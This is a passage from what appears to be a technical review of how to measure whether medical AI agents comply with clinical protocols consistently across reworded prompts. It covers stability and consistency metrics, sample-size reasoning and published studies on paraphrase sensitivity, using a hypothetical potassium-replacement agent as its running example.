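They then subtract the expected noise, 0.16 / 5 = 0.032, which leaves 0.048. (They set negative results to zero.) The square root is 0.22, so after correction, the agent's compliance under a given wording typically differs from its mean across wordings by about 22 percentage points.

The stability score ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 minus the square root of the corrected variance divided by its largest possible value. With four wordings, that largest value is 1/3, which occurs when the agent always complies under two wordings and never complies under the other two. The potassium agent scores 1 − √(0.048 / 0.333) = 0.62. The score measures only stability, so an agent that never complies under any wording scores 1.

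The correction subtracts slightly too much when the wordings differ, because it calculates the noise as though they all had the same compliance rate. This hardly matters with the 100 runs per wording that Libert and colleagues used. With five runs, estimating the noise from each wording's own variance is better. That gives 0.10 / 4 = 0.025 and leaves 0.055 for wording.

Neither version can make up for a test that is too small. If the four wordings were equally good and the four failures fell at random among the 20 runs, the failures would bunch together at least this much about 13% of the time. The table therefore gives a reason to suspect wording D but doesn't prove that it is worse. Libert and colleagues ran five paraphrases 100 times each at each of five levels of severity. They calculate that this design has a better than 80% chance of detecting a true standard deviation of 5 points between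 paraphrases. Chance alone gives a single wording's rate a standard deviation of up to 5 points with 100 runs and up to 22 points with five.

Few hospitals will run one patient's case 500 times, and they don't need to if they test many patients. Running 100 patients' cases five times each with every wording gives 500 runs per wording. It also lets the tester check whether wording D is bad for everyone or only for this patient.

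More patients do not make up for having few wordings, though. The uncertainty in mean compliance over N patients, W wordings and R runs is roughly

V(patients)/N + V(wordings)/W + V(combinations)/(N × W) + V(runs)/(N × W × R)

where each V is a variance, and "combinations" covers wordings that cause trouble only for particular patients. The second term shrinks only as W grows. If compliance varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test with four wordings leaves a standard error of at least 5 points, even with 10,000 patients. That is a problem for a hospital whose doctors write as they please. A hospital that will make everyone use wording A can ignore the term and simply test wording A.

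According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), variation due to items, prompt variants and repeated runs shrinks as the tester averages over more of each, but the effects of the temperature, model and scoring method do not change however large the test is. The tester can learn about these effects only by changing the temperature, model or scoring method and repeating the test, and should otherwise report them separately from the main estimate.

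### The measures of Rabanser and colleagues

Rabanser and colleagues developed the best-known set of measures for agents. Their definitions of consistency, prompt robustness and compliance each cover part of compliance stability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers under a written policy. The team used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. The 165 GAIA questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model ran every task five times and also received five paraphrases of it. The temperature was zero, except for reasoning models, which do not let users set it.

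Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs on that task that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36, and two give 0.04. Treating the four wordings of the potassium case as four tasks, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.60. This is pairwise disagreement on another scale. To convert it back, subtract the score from 1, halve the result and, for five runs, multiply by 5/4, which returns the 0.25 found earlier.

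An agent that fails every run has p = 0 and still gets a perfect consistency score, since (0 − 1)² = 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results website, explains that the formula in the preprint was wrong. That formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Consistency scores quoted from the preprint are therefore out of date.

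Prompt robustness is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording, with a ceiling of 1. Its value for the potassium agent depends heavily on which wording the tester treats as the original:

| Original wording | Compliance on the original | Compliance on the other three | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

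With wording C as the original, two of the other wordings do better and one does much worse, and the differences cancel exactly, so the ratio is 1. With wording D as the original, the ratio would be 2.33, but the ceiling reduces it to 1. The agent has the same weakness whichever wording is the original, but two of the three choices give it a perfect score.

Flips can cancel across patients too. If an agent places the potassium orders for patient 1 but not patient 2, and does the reverse after the prompt is reworded, the ratio is 1 even though both decisions changed.

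The third measure is compliance. GPT-4o scores it by comparing the record of each run with a list of rules. For the airline tasks, the rules include verifying the customer's identity and refunding the right amount.

The figures below illustrate these definitions with results for individual models. They come from the tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *Agent: GPT-5.5* and *Benchmark: GAIA*.

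| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, was the least accurate of the 15 on GAIA but tied for the highest outcome consistency because it failed most questions every time. GPT-5.5 got nearly five times as many right, but its outcome consistency was only 0.60, the same as the invented potassium agent's, so two of its runs on the same question ended differently about a quarter of the time. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku matched GPT-5.5's perfect prompt robustness while completing a fifth of the tasks. GPT-5.2 broke the rules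 slightly less often than GPT-5.5 but completed far fewer tasks, which is possible because an agent can satisfy this kind of compliance without completing the task.

Averaged over both benchmarks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 and prompt robustness from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid gains in accuracy. Most models performed well despite injected tool failures and changed data formats, but their robustness to paraphrases varied widely. Paraphrases hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because an airline task allows only a few sensible actions, while misreading a research question can lead the agent to search for the wrong thing.

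They also report that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be true, but part of the difference arises because accuracy limits how low the consistency score can go. An agent with 12.9% accuracy fails most of its runs, so its outcome consistency cannot fall below about 0.55, while an agent with 62.8% accuracy can score as low as 0.07. Consistency scores are therefore hard to compare between models whose accuracy differs a lot.

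None of these tasks is medical, and each benchmark used only one agent design. The authors add that testing at temperature zero may overestimate reliability for agents that need a higher temperature to perform best. The measures would be fairly easy to apply in a hospital if the tester defines success as ending in a permitted action and never reports consistency without the compliance rate.

### Kappa and intraclass correlation

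High agreement can also arise by chance. Suppose an agent complies for 95 of 100 patients under each of two wordings. If the failures strike at random, the results will still match for 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of patients. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example kappa is 0. If the same five patients fail under both wordings, observed agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. The agent is equally compliant in both cases, but the remedy differs. The tester should look for what the failing patients have in common if kappa is near 1, but there is probably nothing special about them if it is near 0.

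*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends using at least three paraphrases and reporting kappa across them. This is sensible for labeling documents, the paper's subject, but kappa is a poor main measure of guideline compliance. An agent that complies for 99% of patients and fails at random for the rest has a kappa near 0. For an agent that never complies, kappa is undefined because chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

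Intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between groups. When the potassium runs are grouped by wording, the corrected variance is 0.055 between wordings and 0.125 within them. The second figure is the raw 0.10 multiplied by 5/4, again because there are only five runs. The correlation is therefore 0.055 / 0.18 = 0.31. The two rates of disagreement give the same result, 1 − 0.25 / 0.36 = 0.31. The correlation would be 0 if wording made no difference and 1 if wording alone determined the outcome.

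Testers can also group runs by patient to measure how closely repeated runs on the same patient agree. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) did this for programming problems and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. Runs on the same problem mostly had the same outcome, so repeating them added little information about the model's average.

### How many runs are enough

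An interval around each rate shows how little a few runs can establish. The textbook formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down for small samples and rates near 0 or 1. For five successes out of five, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

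[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For wordings A and B, with five out of five, the interval runs from 0.57 to 1.00. For wording D, with two out of five, it runs from 0.12 to 0.77. The overlap is another sign that five runs are too few to tell which wording is better. For all 20 runs together, the interval is 0.58 to 0.92.

Even that last interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the 20 runs are independent, and runs that share a wording resemble each other. A common adjustment divides the number of runs by the *design effect*:

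1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of runs in each group and r is the intraclass correlation. With five runs per wording and a correlation of 0.31, the design effect is 2.2, so the 20 runs provide about as much information as nine independent runs. The Wilson interval then widens to between 0.47 and 0.95. This interval is rough because four wordings are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but it reflects the uncertainty better than the narrower one.

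A hospital can use the same formula to help decide how to spend its testing budget. Suppose it can afford 2,000 runs and the correlation within patients is 0.59, the lowest value in the programming study.

| Design | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients, 20 runs each | 12.2 | 164 |
| 400 patients, 5 runs each | 3.4 | 595 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the first design is equivalent to only 105 independent runs and the second to 417. Medical agents may behave differently from programming models, but adding patients is nearly always better than adding runs for estimating mean compliance. Faghih and colleagues tested two wordings of half the questions in each of six benchmarks, which takes as much compute as one ordinary benchmark run. On all but the smallest benchmark, this estimated average success about as precisely as the ordinary run estimated accuracy.

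Testers still need at least two runs per wording to separate the effect of wording from chance, and at least k runs to estimate pass^k. A reasonable compromise is to run every patient a few times under each wording, then rerun the patients whose results varied. Testers should leave those extra runs out of the mean, because they come from patients chosen for being unstable.

The patients must also differ from one another. Ten records with a potassium of 3.1 and different names are close to being one case, and an agent that misreads the protocol will probably fail on all ten. The tester should group such records and calculate uncertainty over the groups, for example with the bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws whole groups at random, with all their runs, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of those results gives the uncertainty interval. Drawing single runs instead would count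 near-copies as independent evidence.

Sample size matters most when a test finds no failures. If an agent's true failure rate is f, the chance of no failure in 300 independent runs is (1 − f)^300. This falls to 5% when f is about 1%, so after 300 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit when there are no failures is 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the threshold the hospital sets and on the harm a failure could do.

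This holds only if the 300 runs are independent. If they came from 15 patients with 20 runs each, and the correlation within patients were again 0.59, they would provide only as much information as about 25 independent runs. Observing no failures would then be compatible with a failure rate of roughly 11%.

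## When the wording of the prompt changes the decision

Medical models often change their answer when a question is reworded without changing any clinical facts. In one 2026 experiment, sixteen small models did so on 7% to 17% of rewordings. In another, with three models run on a local computer, the preferred next action changed in 39% to 58% of comparisons. Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, written cases and models much less capable than the best current ones, so it is a better guide to which changes in wording cause problems than to how often a hospital's agent would fail.

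### Building a paraphrase

At least three things can vary in a medical agent's prompt: the doctor's instruction, any message from the patient, and the format of the record data. The tester should change only one at a time. If the instruction and the record format change together and the agent then omits the potassium, the tester cannot tell which change caused the omission.

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini reword 200 medical questions in ten ways each. It spelled out or introduced abbreviations, swapped clinical terms for everyday ones or vice versa, reordered sentences, switched between active and passive voice, reframed the question, changed the documentation style or layout, and trimmed redundant words. The researchers told it not to change numbers, units, negation, timing, side of the body, severity, drugs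 or doses.

A model can break such rules, so the team checked the rewordings with three models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Textual similarity scores are too crude for this check, because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" look almost the same. A rewording passed if at least two of the three models judged that it followed from the original and the original followed from it. The team then used GPT-5.2 and a medical model to look for changes in clinical meaning, and a clinician separately reviewed every rewording that had passed the first check. Of 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed the first check and 1,761 reached the final set.

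The procedure is careful, but only one clinician took part, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed. The clinician also never saw the 224 rewordings that the software rejected. Some of those were probably valid, and they may have been the ones that differed most from the original. In a hospital test, two clinicians should judge each rewording separately. The most useful question is whether the rewording changes which actions are permitted for the patient, which is easier to answer than whether two sentences mean the same thing.

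Here are six versions of the potassium request, for the patient whose level is 3.1:

| Version | Kind of change | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "Look up the latest K+ and act on it as the potassium protocol requires." | Valid paraphrase | Replacement and a repeat test |
| "Carry out the potassium protocol for this patient, using the most recent result." | Valid paraphrase | Replacement and a repeat test |
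| "Tell me whether this patient needs potassium under the protocol." | Invalid paraphrase | A correct answer, with no order |
| The original request, with a note that the patient owns a dog | Irrelevant detail | Replacement and a repeat test |
| The original request, with no potassium result in the record | Missing fact | Order a test or report the gap |
| The original request, plus "I'm certain the threshold is 3.0, so leave it." | Pressure from a confident user | Point out the 3.5 threshold and ask the doctor to confirm |

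The invalid paraphrase is easy to mistake for a valid one because it concerns the same patient, protocol and result as the original prompt. But it asks for information instead of orders, so an agent that replies "yes, 40 mEq" and stops has done what the doctor asked. A tester who counted this as a failure would wrongly report instability.

An agent that placed the same two orders in all six cases would be wrong in three of them. Irrelevant detail, like paraphrase, should not change the decision, but the remedy may differ. A hospital can give doctors a standard wording, whereas it would have to filter the record to keep the dog out of the prompt. Prompts with missing facts or added pressure measure whether an agent responds properly to a real change in its situation, so a stability figure that combines them with paraphrases is not meaningful.

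### Exam questions in new words

Alkaeed and colleagues gave the original questions and the accepted rewordings to seven general and nine medical models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each. Half the questions came from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, and half from DiagnosisQA, a set of diagnostic questions. Each question had five answer options, always in the same order. The team chose the answer letter with the highest probability rather than sampling, so any change of answer was due to the wording.

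The models chose a different option than they had on the original wording for 7% to 17% of rewordings, depending on the model and the question set. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct. Each question had about nine accepted rewordings, so even a low rate per rewording affects many questions.

The best figure, 15%, was for Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MedQA, where it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. A model with few right answers has few to lose, so this figure can mislead, as can the stability of Hariprasad's "reliably incorrect" models. Llama 3.1 8B is more reassuring because it tied for the highest accuracy on DiagnosisQA, 80%, and changed its answer on only 7% of rewordings there.

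Reframing the question was among the most disruptive changes for nearly all the models. Replacing clinical terms with everyday ones was also very disruptive, especially on MedQA. Using abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice mattered less. If this holds for agents, a patient's own description of symptoms may cause more problems than a doctor's shorthand for them.

A model's confidence was a poor predictor of whether rewording a question would change its answer. Mistral 7B put an average probability of 91% on its chosen answers to the original MedQA questions, but got 38% of them right and changed its answer on 15% of the rewordings. Across models, the size of the change in confidence was only weakly linked to how often the answer changed. A hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a doctor would therefore miss many unstable ones, at least with models like these.

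The main results used compressed versions of the models, which store each parameter in about four bits to save memory. The team repeated the test at 16-bit precision with eight of the larger models and describes the effect of compression as small, which is fair as an average. But on DiagnosisQA, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 3% of rewordings at 16-bit precision and 7% when compressed. A hospital that compresses a model to run it on its own computers should test the compressed version.

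### Patients' own messages

Patients word their messages differently from exam questions. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues examined whether the style of a message changes the advice a patient gets. They started from 61 cancer cases with patient questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing cases where the patient's sex mattered clinically. They altered each in nine ways and gave the altered versions to GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med.

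Each model answered three times at a temperature of 0.7. A small Llama model then classified whether the answers advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or receive a further clinical resource. The researchers also resampled answers to the unaltered messages to measure how often the advice changed by chance. The table shows how far the rate of change exceeded that level, in percentage points, for five of the nine alterations.

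| Alteration | Manage at home | See a clinician | Further resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The largest effects come from the rewordings that least preserve the original meaning. Colourful language lengthened the average cancer message from 115 to 132 words, so it added content as well as tone. Uncertain language can change the medical history, since a patient who is unsure whether the pain is worse gives the doctor different information from one who is sure. Two other alterations swapped or removed the patient's gender, which changes a fact about the patient even when it should not affect the treatment.

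Exclamation marks, typing errors, extra spaces, lower case and capitals carry almost no clinical information, but they still changed the advice on managing at home by 5.4 to 7.0 points more than resampling did. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because it is hard to see why a doctor would treat a patient differently for typing in capitals.

Recommendations also shifted towards less care. Across all nine alterations, models told patients to manage at home about 4 percentage points more often in cases where a clinician had judged that they needed more care. Overall accuracy did not change, so models must have made fewer errors in which they recommended too much care. A clinic that tracked only accuracy would miss that more of its patients were staying at home when they should have been seen. Gourabathina's team reports that women fared worse. With extra spaces in the prompt, for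 example, the error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for female patients than for male patients.

In a second experiment, on diagnosis, Gourabathina and colleagues altered 1,333 clinician-written cases in seven ways and presented them both as written cases and as simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points under every alteration and in every format. This result is harder to interpret, because it is odd that a gender swap, a few typing errors and a page of capitals should all lower accuracy by about the same amount. The models may have been fragile to any change at all, or something in the preparation of the altered cases may have lowered accuracy for all of them.

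Joshi (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. Joshi added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike, or deleted words, at three levels of severity. The models judged the sentiment of short texts, sorted medical abstracts by disease, and answered questions about discharge notes. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 conditions. It fell by more than half in only 15, and 12 of those involved a GPT model.

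The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Joshi measured average performance, which can stay level while individual answers change in both directions. Rewording is also less likely to change how a model classifies an abstract than whether it decides someone should stay at home, because an abstract usually contains many clues to its topic. Deleting words did the most harm in Joshi's tests, but deletion removes facts. A model may be responding reasonably if its answer changes when "icterus" is deleted from "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the eyes).

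### Irrelevant details in a psychiatric risk score

Patient records contain many details that have no bearing on a clinical decision. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested whether such details change a model's estimate of how likely a psychiatric patient is to need hospital admission. They generated 50 synthetic patients with 15 features each, including diagnosis, depression score and sleep. They then added, five at a time, up to 50 irrelevant details such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient picks up litter. Four models scored every version five times under each of four prompts, for a total of 44,000 runs.

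For each patient, the team measured how far the average score shifted from the score without the added details. The abstract reports a significant increase across all models and prompts. However, the shift met the paper's corrected threshold for growing with the number of details in only 8 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt: all four for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

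The paper also finds that the first five details caused the largest jump, and concludes that even a little irrelevant material can shift a model's scores. Part of this jump comes from how distance is measured. The score without added details is the baseline, so its distance is zero by definition, but any second set of runs would differ from it somewhat by chance. If a single run's score has a standard deviation of 1 point, two averages of five runs will differ by about 0.5 points on average even when the prompt is identical. A second set of runs on the original patients would have been the fair comparison. The growth in distance after the first five details is better evidence, although scores also became more variable as details were added, which alone would increase the measured distance.

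The study's list of supposedly insignificant details includes relationship status and exercise, which a psychiatrist might reasonably want to know about. Other details are clearly irrelevant, yet models cited them to justify changing a score. In one answer, a model subtracted 0.2 from a patient's risk for liking vegetables. In another, a model added 0.5 for having a driving licence, which it described as a potential barrier to getting care. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not reflect how the models arrived at the scores, but a doctor reading them would have good reason to distrust the result.

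The four prompts asked for different things: a plain score, formal causal reasoning, attention to the personal consequences for the patient, and the judgement of a clinical expert. A model that gives a higher score when told to emphasise vulnerability is therefore following its instructions. The causal prompt changed how much the scores moved in all four models, and the change was statistically significant by the ordinary threshold. The team suggests that this happened because the prompt told the model to put a number on every feature, which is plausible but untested. If so, a hospital could make scores less stable by asking for a more rigorous-looking answer.

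### Diagnoses and actions

Prompt wording seems to affect actions more than diagnoses, which matters for agents because they have to act. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, ran three models of 12 to 20 billion parameters on an ordinary workstation. The test cases were six invented emergency patients, such as one with pneumonia progressing to sepsis, who got worse over three stages. At each stage, the model assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions, including antibiotics, oxygen, intravenous fluids and transfer to intensive care. The 21 versions of the prompt differed in politeness, punctuation, tone, length, urgency and similar features.

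Rewording the prompt shifted the probabilities of actions more than those of diagnoses in every combination of model and standing instructions. By the last stage, under the ordinary instructions, reworded prompts gave a different top action from the neutral prompt in 39% of comparisons for Gemma 3 12B, 47% for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 58% for gpt-oss 20B.

These rates overstate the effect of paraphrase. The temperature was 0.2, so some switches would have occurred with no change of wording. Harada ran everything three times but does not report how often the same prompt led to a different top action. Some versions also changed the urgency of the request or the tolerance for risk, which might change a doctor's decision too. A patient in septic shock needs antibiotics, fluids and oxygen more or less at once, so an agent that ranks a different one first may still be within the permitted actions, and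 no clinician judged the answers.

Comparing diagnoses with actions is more useful than looking at the rates, because the diagnoses and actions came from the same prompts and runs. The comparison fits the potassium case, in which the agent recognises that 3.1 is low under either wording but places the orders under only one. The agent would appear stable in a test that checked only whether it identified the problem.

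Harada also found that models' answers were internally inconsistent. By the last stage, the top action Gemma 3 named at the end of an answer matched the action it had given the highest probability in that same answer less than 40% of the time. The probabilities a model writes in its answer are therefore a poor substitute for observing what the agent does.

### Guideline questions and role prompts

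Many developers begin a prompt by giving the model a profession. This does not change the clinical facts or the request, so it is a paraphrase by the definition used here and should not affect compliance, except perhaps to improve it.

In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) tested this on a dental guideline. Vital pulp therapy tries to keep the living tissue inside a damaged tooth, and the alternative is often a root canal. They turned a position statement from the European Society of Endodontology into 26 yes/no statements. Two people each put every statement to GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash three times a day for three days, with and without the sentence "You are an experienced endodontist." This gave 3,744 responses.

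Accuracy was between 91% and 97% for every model under both prompts, but the mix of false positives and false negatives varied. In a false positive, the model accepts a statement that the guideline rejects, for example that pulp therapy suits a permanent tooth with a lesion at its root, where the pulp is probably dead. In a false negative, the model rejects a statement that the guideline supports, which could send a patient for an unnecessary root canal.

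| Model | False positives, no role | False positives, role | False negatives, no role | False negatives, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 15.9% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.3% | 6.3% | not given | 0% |

With the role prompt, Gemini seemed less likely to endorse pulp therapy, while DeepSeek produced fewer false positives and no false negatives. But none of the changes within a model was statistically significant. The analysis used one observer's ratings, and the percentages fit 12 statements with the correct answer "yes", each asked nine times. Gemini's wrong answers would then have risen from 4 to 11 out of 108. A single statement that Gemini got right without the role prompt and wrong with it could account for nearly all of that increase.

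The study therefore gives a reason to check the direction of errors but does not establish that role prompts change it. For the potassium protocol, a tester could check this without extra work by counting omitted orders separately from orders for patients who should not get them. A wording that reduced one kind of error and increased the other could leave the compliance rate unchanged.

Hariprasad found larger effects in small models. One of the five prompt styles told the model to answer as a practising physician, and Hariprasad reports in the abstract that this consistently reduced accuracy. Across the four instruction-tuned models, accuracy was lower than with the original wording in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question set. Phi-3 Mini dropped from 44.5% to 26.5% on MedQA. On questions about research abstracts, however, Llama 3.2 rose from 59.5% to 65% and Phi-3 Mini from 42.5%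 to 47.5%. The test cut off each response after ten tokens, so a model that began in character, with a greeting or some explanation, may not have reached its answer.

In *Prompt engineering in consistency and reliability with the evidence-based guideline for LLMs*, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked several older models whether they agreed with the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' recommendations on osteoarthritis. They used different prompt styles and asked each question five times in each style. The best combination of model and prompt, which used GPT-4, matched the guideline in 62.9% of answers. Agreement between repeats ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance, depending on both the model and the prompt. No prompt style was best for every model, and the dental study, which used much more accurate models, suggests the same.

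### Medical fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, in this case on medical text. Clinical notes use "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" in similar contexts, so a model fine-tuned on thousands of notes should be less likely to respond differently depending on which term the prompt uses.

*Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos-Arroyo et al., 2024) provided the first good evidence that medical models can be more sensitive to wording than general ones. The study tested seven models on instructions that doctors had written for a range of clinical text tasks. Performance varied substantially between instructions for all seven, especially for the models trained on clinical data. These were early models, though, and a medical model can differ from a general one in age and basic design as well as training.

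Alkaeed and colleagues compared each of seven medical models with a general model of the same family and size on two question sets, making 14 comparisons. Only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference in how often the models changed their answers when questions were reworded. On MedQA, the medical version of Qwen 2.5 7B changed its answer more often than the general version, by 5 percentage points. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests. If fine-tuning made no difference and the 14 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 51%.

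The direction of the differences is slightly more informative. On DiagnosisQA, four medical models were more stable than their partners and three were less stable, with an average difference close to zero. On the harder MedQA questions, six of the seven were less stable, and the average drop across all seven pairs was 2.5 points. This is weak evidence that medical training slightly reduces stability, since a six-to-one split would not be very unusual by chance. One pair also barely tests the effect, because the medical version of Qwen 2.5 3B had the same accuracy and average confidence as the general version on both question sets, so its extra training seems to have changed very little.

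Hariprasad's results for Meditron-7B are weaker evidence against medical models than the gap in its scores suggests. The model, which had further training on medical papers and guidelines, got 4% of MedQA questions right in their original wording and 26.5% to 30.5% in the other four styles. But it has had no instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks, and on one question set 99% of its responses contained no usable answer. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the gap is mostly the difference between failing to answer and guessing.

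These comparisons therefore don't support the claim that medical fine-tuning makes a model stable, and they only slightly support the opposite claim. Fine-tuning may still be worthwhile for other reasons. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the medical version of Qwen 3 8B, which scored 72% on MedQA against 56% for the general version. But it also had the highest share of questions, 37%, on which at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right.

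### Why equivalent wordings lead to different answers

Rewording a prompt can change a model's decision partly because it shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow, even when the meaning stays the same. A typing error can do this too, because it can split a word into different tokens. The model has no separate step that extracts the clinical facts from the prompt and discards the wording. Training may teach a model to give similar answers to equivalent prompts, but does not guarantee this.

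Small shifts in probability matter most when two answers are almost equally likely. If a model gives 52% to ordering potassium and 48% to stopping, a rewording that raises the odds of stopping by a tenth makes stopping the more likely choice. At 90% to 10%, the odds would have to rise more than ninefold. In an agent, the effect can also build up, because the model's first step becomes part of the text that determines the next. This may be one reason every model's answers differed more between prompts at the last stage than at the first in Harada's tests. But the patients were also sicker by then, and Harada did not run the last stage on its own to separate the two causes.

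One conjecture is that most changed answers are close calls of this sort. Alkaeed and colleagues found that confidence moved by only 4 to 9 percentage points on average between wordings, which seems to support it. But they defined confidence as the probability of whichever option ranked first, so a model that went from 90% on one answer to 90% on another would show no change. Anyone who can see a model's probabilities could settle the question by measuring the gap between the top two options on the original wording.

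Another conjecture is that wording carries information about the writer. In a model's training text, everyday and clinical language come from different people and lead to different kinds of reply, so a change of style might also change the advice. This would explain why everyday terms disrupted answers more than abbreviations did. Gourabathina and colleagues found a further hint when they removed all gender markers from the messages and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The advice changed by different amounts for patients the model guessed were men and those it guessed were women. But the guesses may follow other features of the message, such as the type of illness, so the guessed gender may not be what altered the advice.

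Harada suggests that a decision to treat depends on a threshold, and that tone or urgency implies how much risk the writer will accept. A model could then give the same diagnosis under different wordings but recommend different actions. This idea seems the most relevant to guidelines, and a protocol with an explicit threshold offers a way to test it. If Harada is right, rewording the prompt should change the decision more often for a patient at 3.4 than for one at 2.6. If it changes the decision as often at 2.6, the agent is probably failing to apply the protocol under some wordings, regardless of the patient's test result.

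### How realistic the tests are

The rate at which a model changes its answers means little if nobody would write the prompts that produced it. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that appeared before late September 2025. Two physicians judged whether a practising clinician could plausibly have put each test to a model during routine work. Only 11 studies clearly met this standard, and another three mixed plausible and implausible tests.

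Of the 19 studies that failed, 15 used prompts meant to mislead the model, such as asking it to explain why a wrong answer was right. Three used inputs that no clinic produces, such as records with medical terms replaced by a masking symbol. One swapped the patient's gender, and it has the same lead author as *The Medium is the Message*. Of all 33 studies, 19 involved relevant clinical experts, but only 8 of those used plausible scenarios.

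The review's rules are useful for building tests. If a fact is missing, the record should read "not documented", as a real one might. Wrong information should enter the way it does on a ward, through a patient's faulty memory or a hurried handover. A patient's age or sex should change only to correct an earlier entry.

Several of the newer studies tested models on text that differs from what they would see in clinical use. Joshi deleted up to half the words in a text at random, which is not how tired or worried people write. Panda and colleagues gave models complete, structured lists of features without clinical notes. Alkaeed and colleagues used rewordings that a clinician could write, but a model wrote them, and the exam questions already contained every relevant fact. An older study by Ceballos-Arroyo and colleagues used more realistic wording because its instructions came from doctors.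 A hospital can do the same by collecting real requests from its staff, removing anything that identifies a patient, and adapting the requests to the test cases.

Implausible tests are still useful. Chang and colleagues accept that deliberate attacks reveal faults that ordinary use might not. Extra spaces also look contrived, but software can easily introduce them when it copies text between systems. However, an artificial test cannot measure how often a fault would occur in practice. If a wording that nobody uses makes the agent omit the potassium, the developers have a fault to investigate, but the hospital cannot tell from this how many of its patients would go without it.

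The choice of models also limits how realistic these experiments are. All the models date from before the second half of 2026, and the strongest is probably Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may well depend less on wording. There is some evidence of this outside medicine. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, rewording did not hurt GPT-5.5's performance on airline tasks, but it did hurt its performance on open-ended research questions. A request to correct a patient's potassium can resemble either kind of task, depending on how much the protocol leaves the agent to work out.

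## When the same prompt gives different decisions

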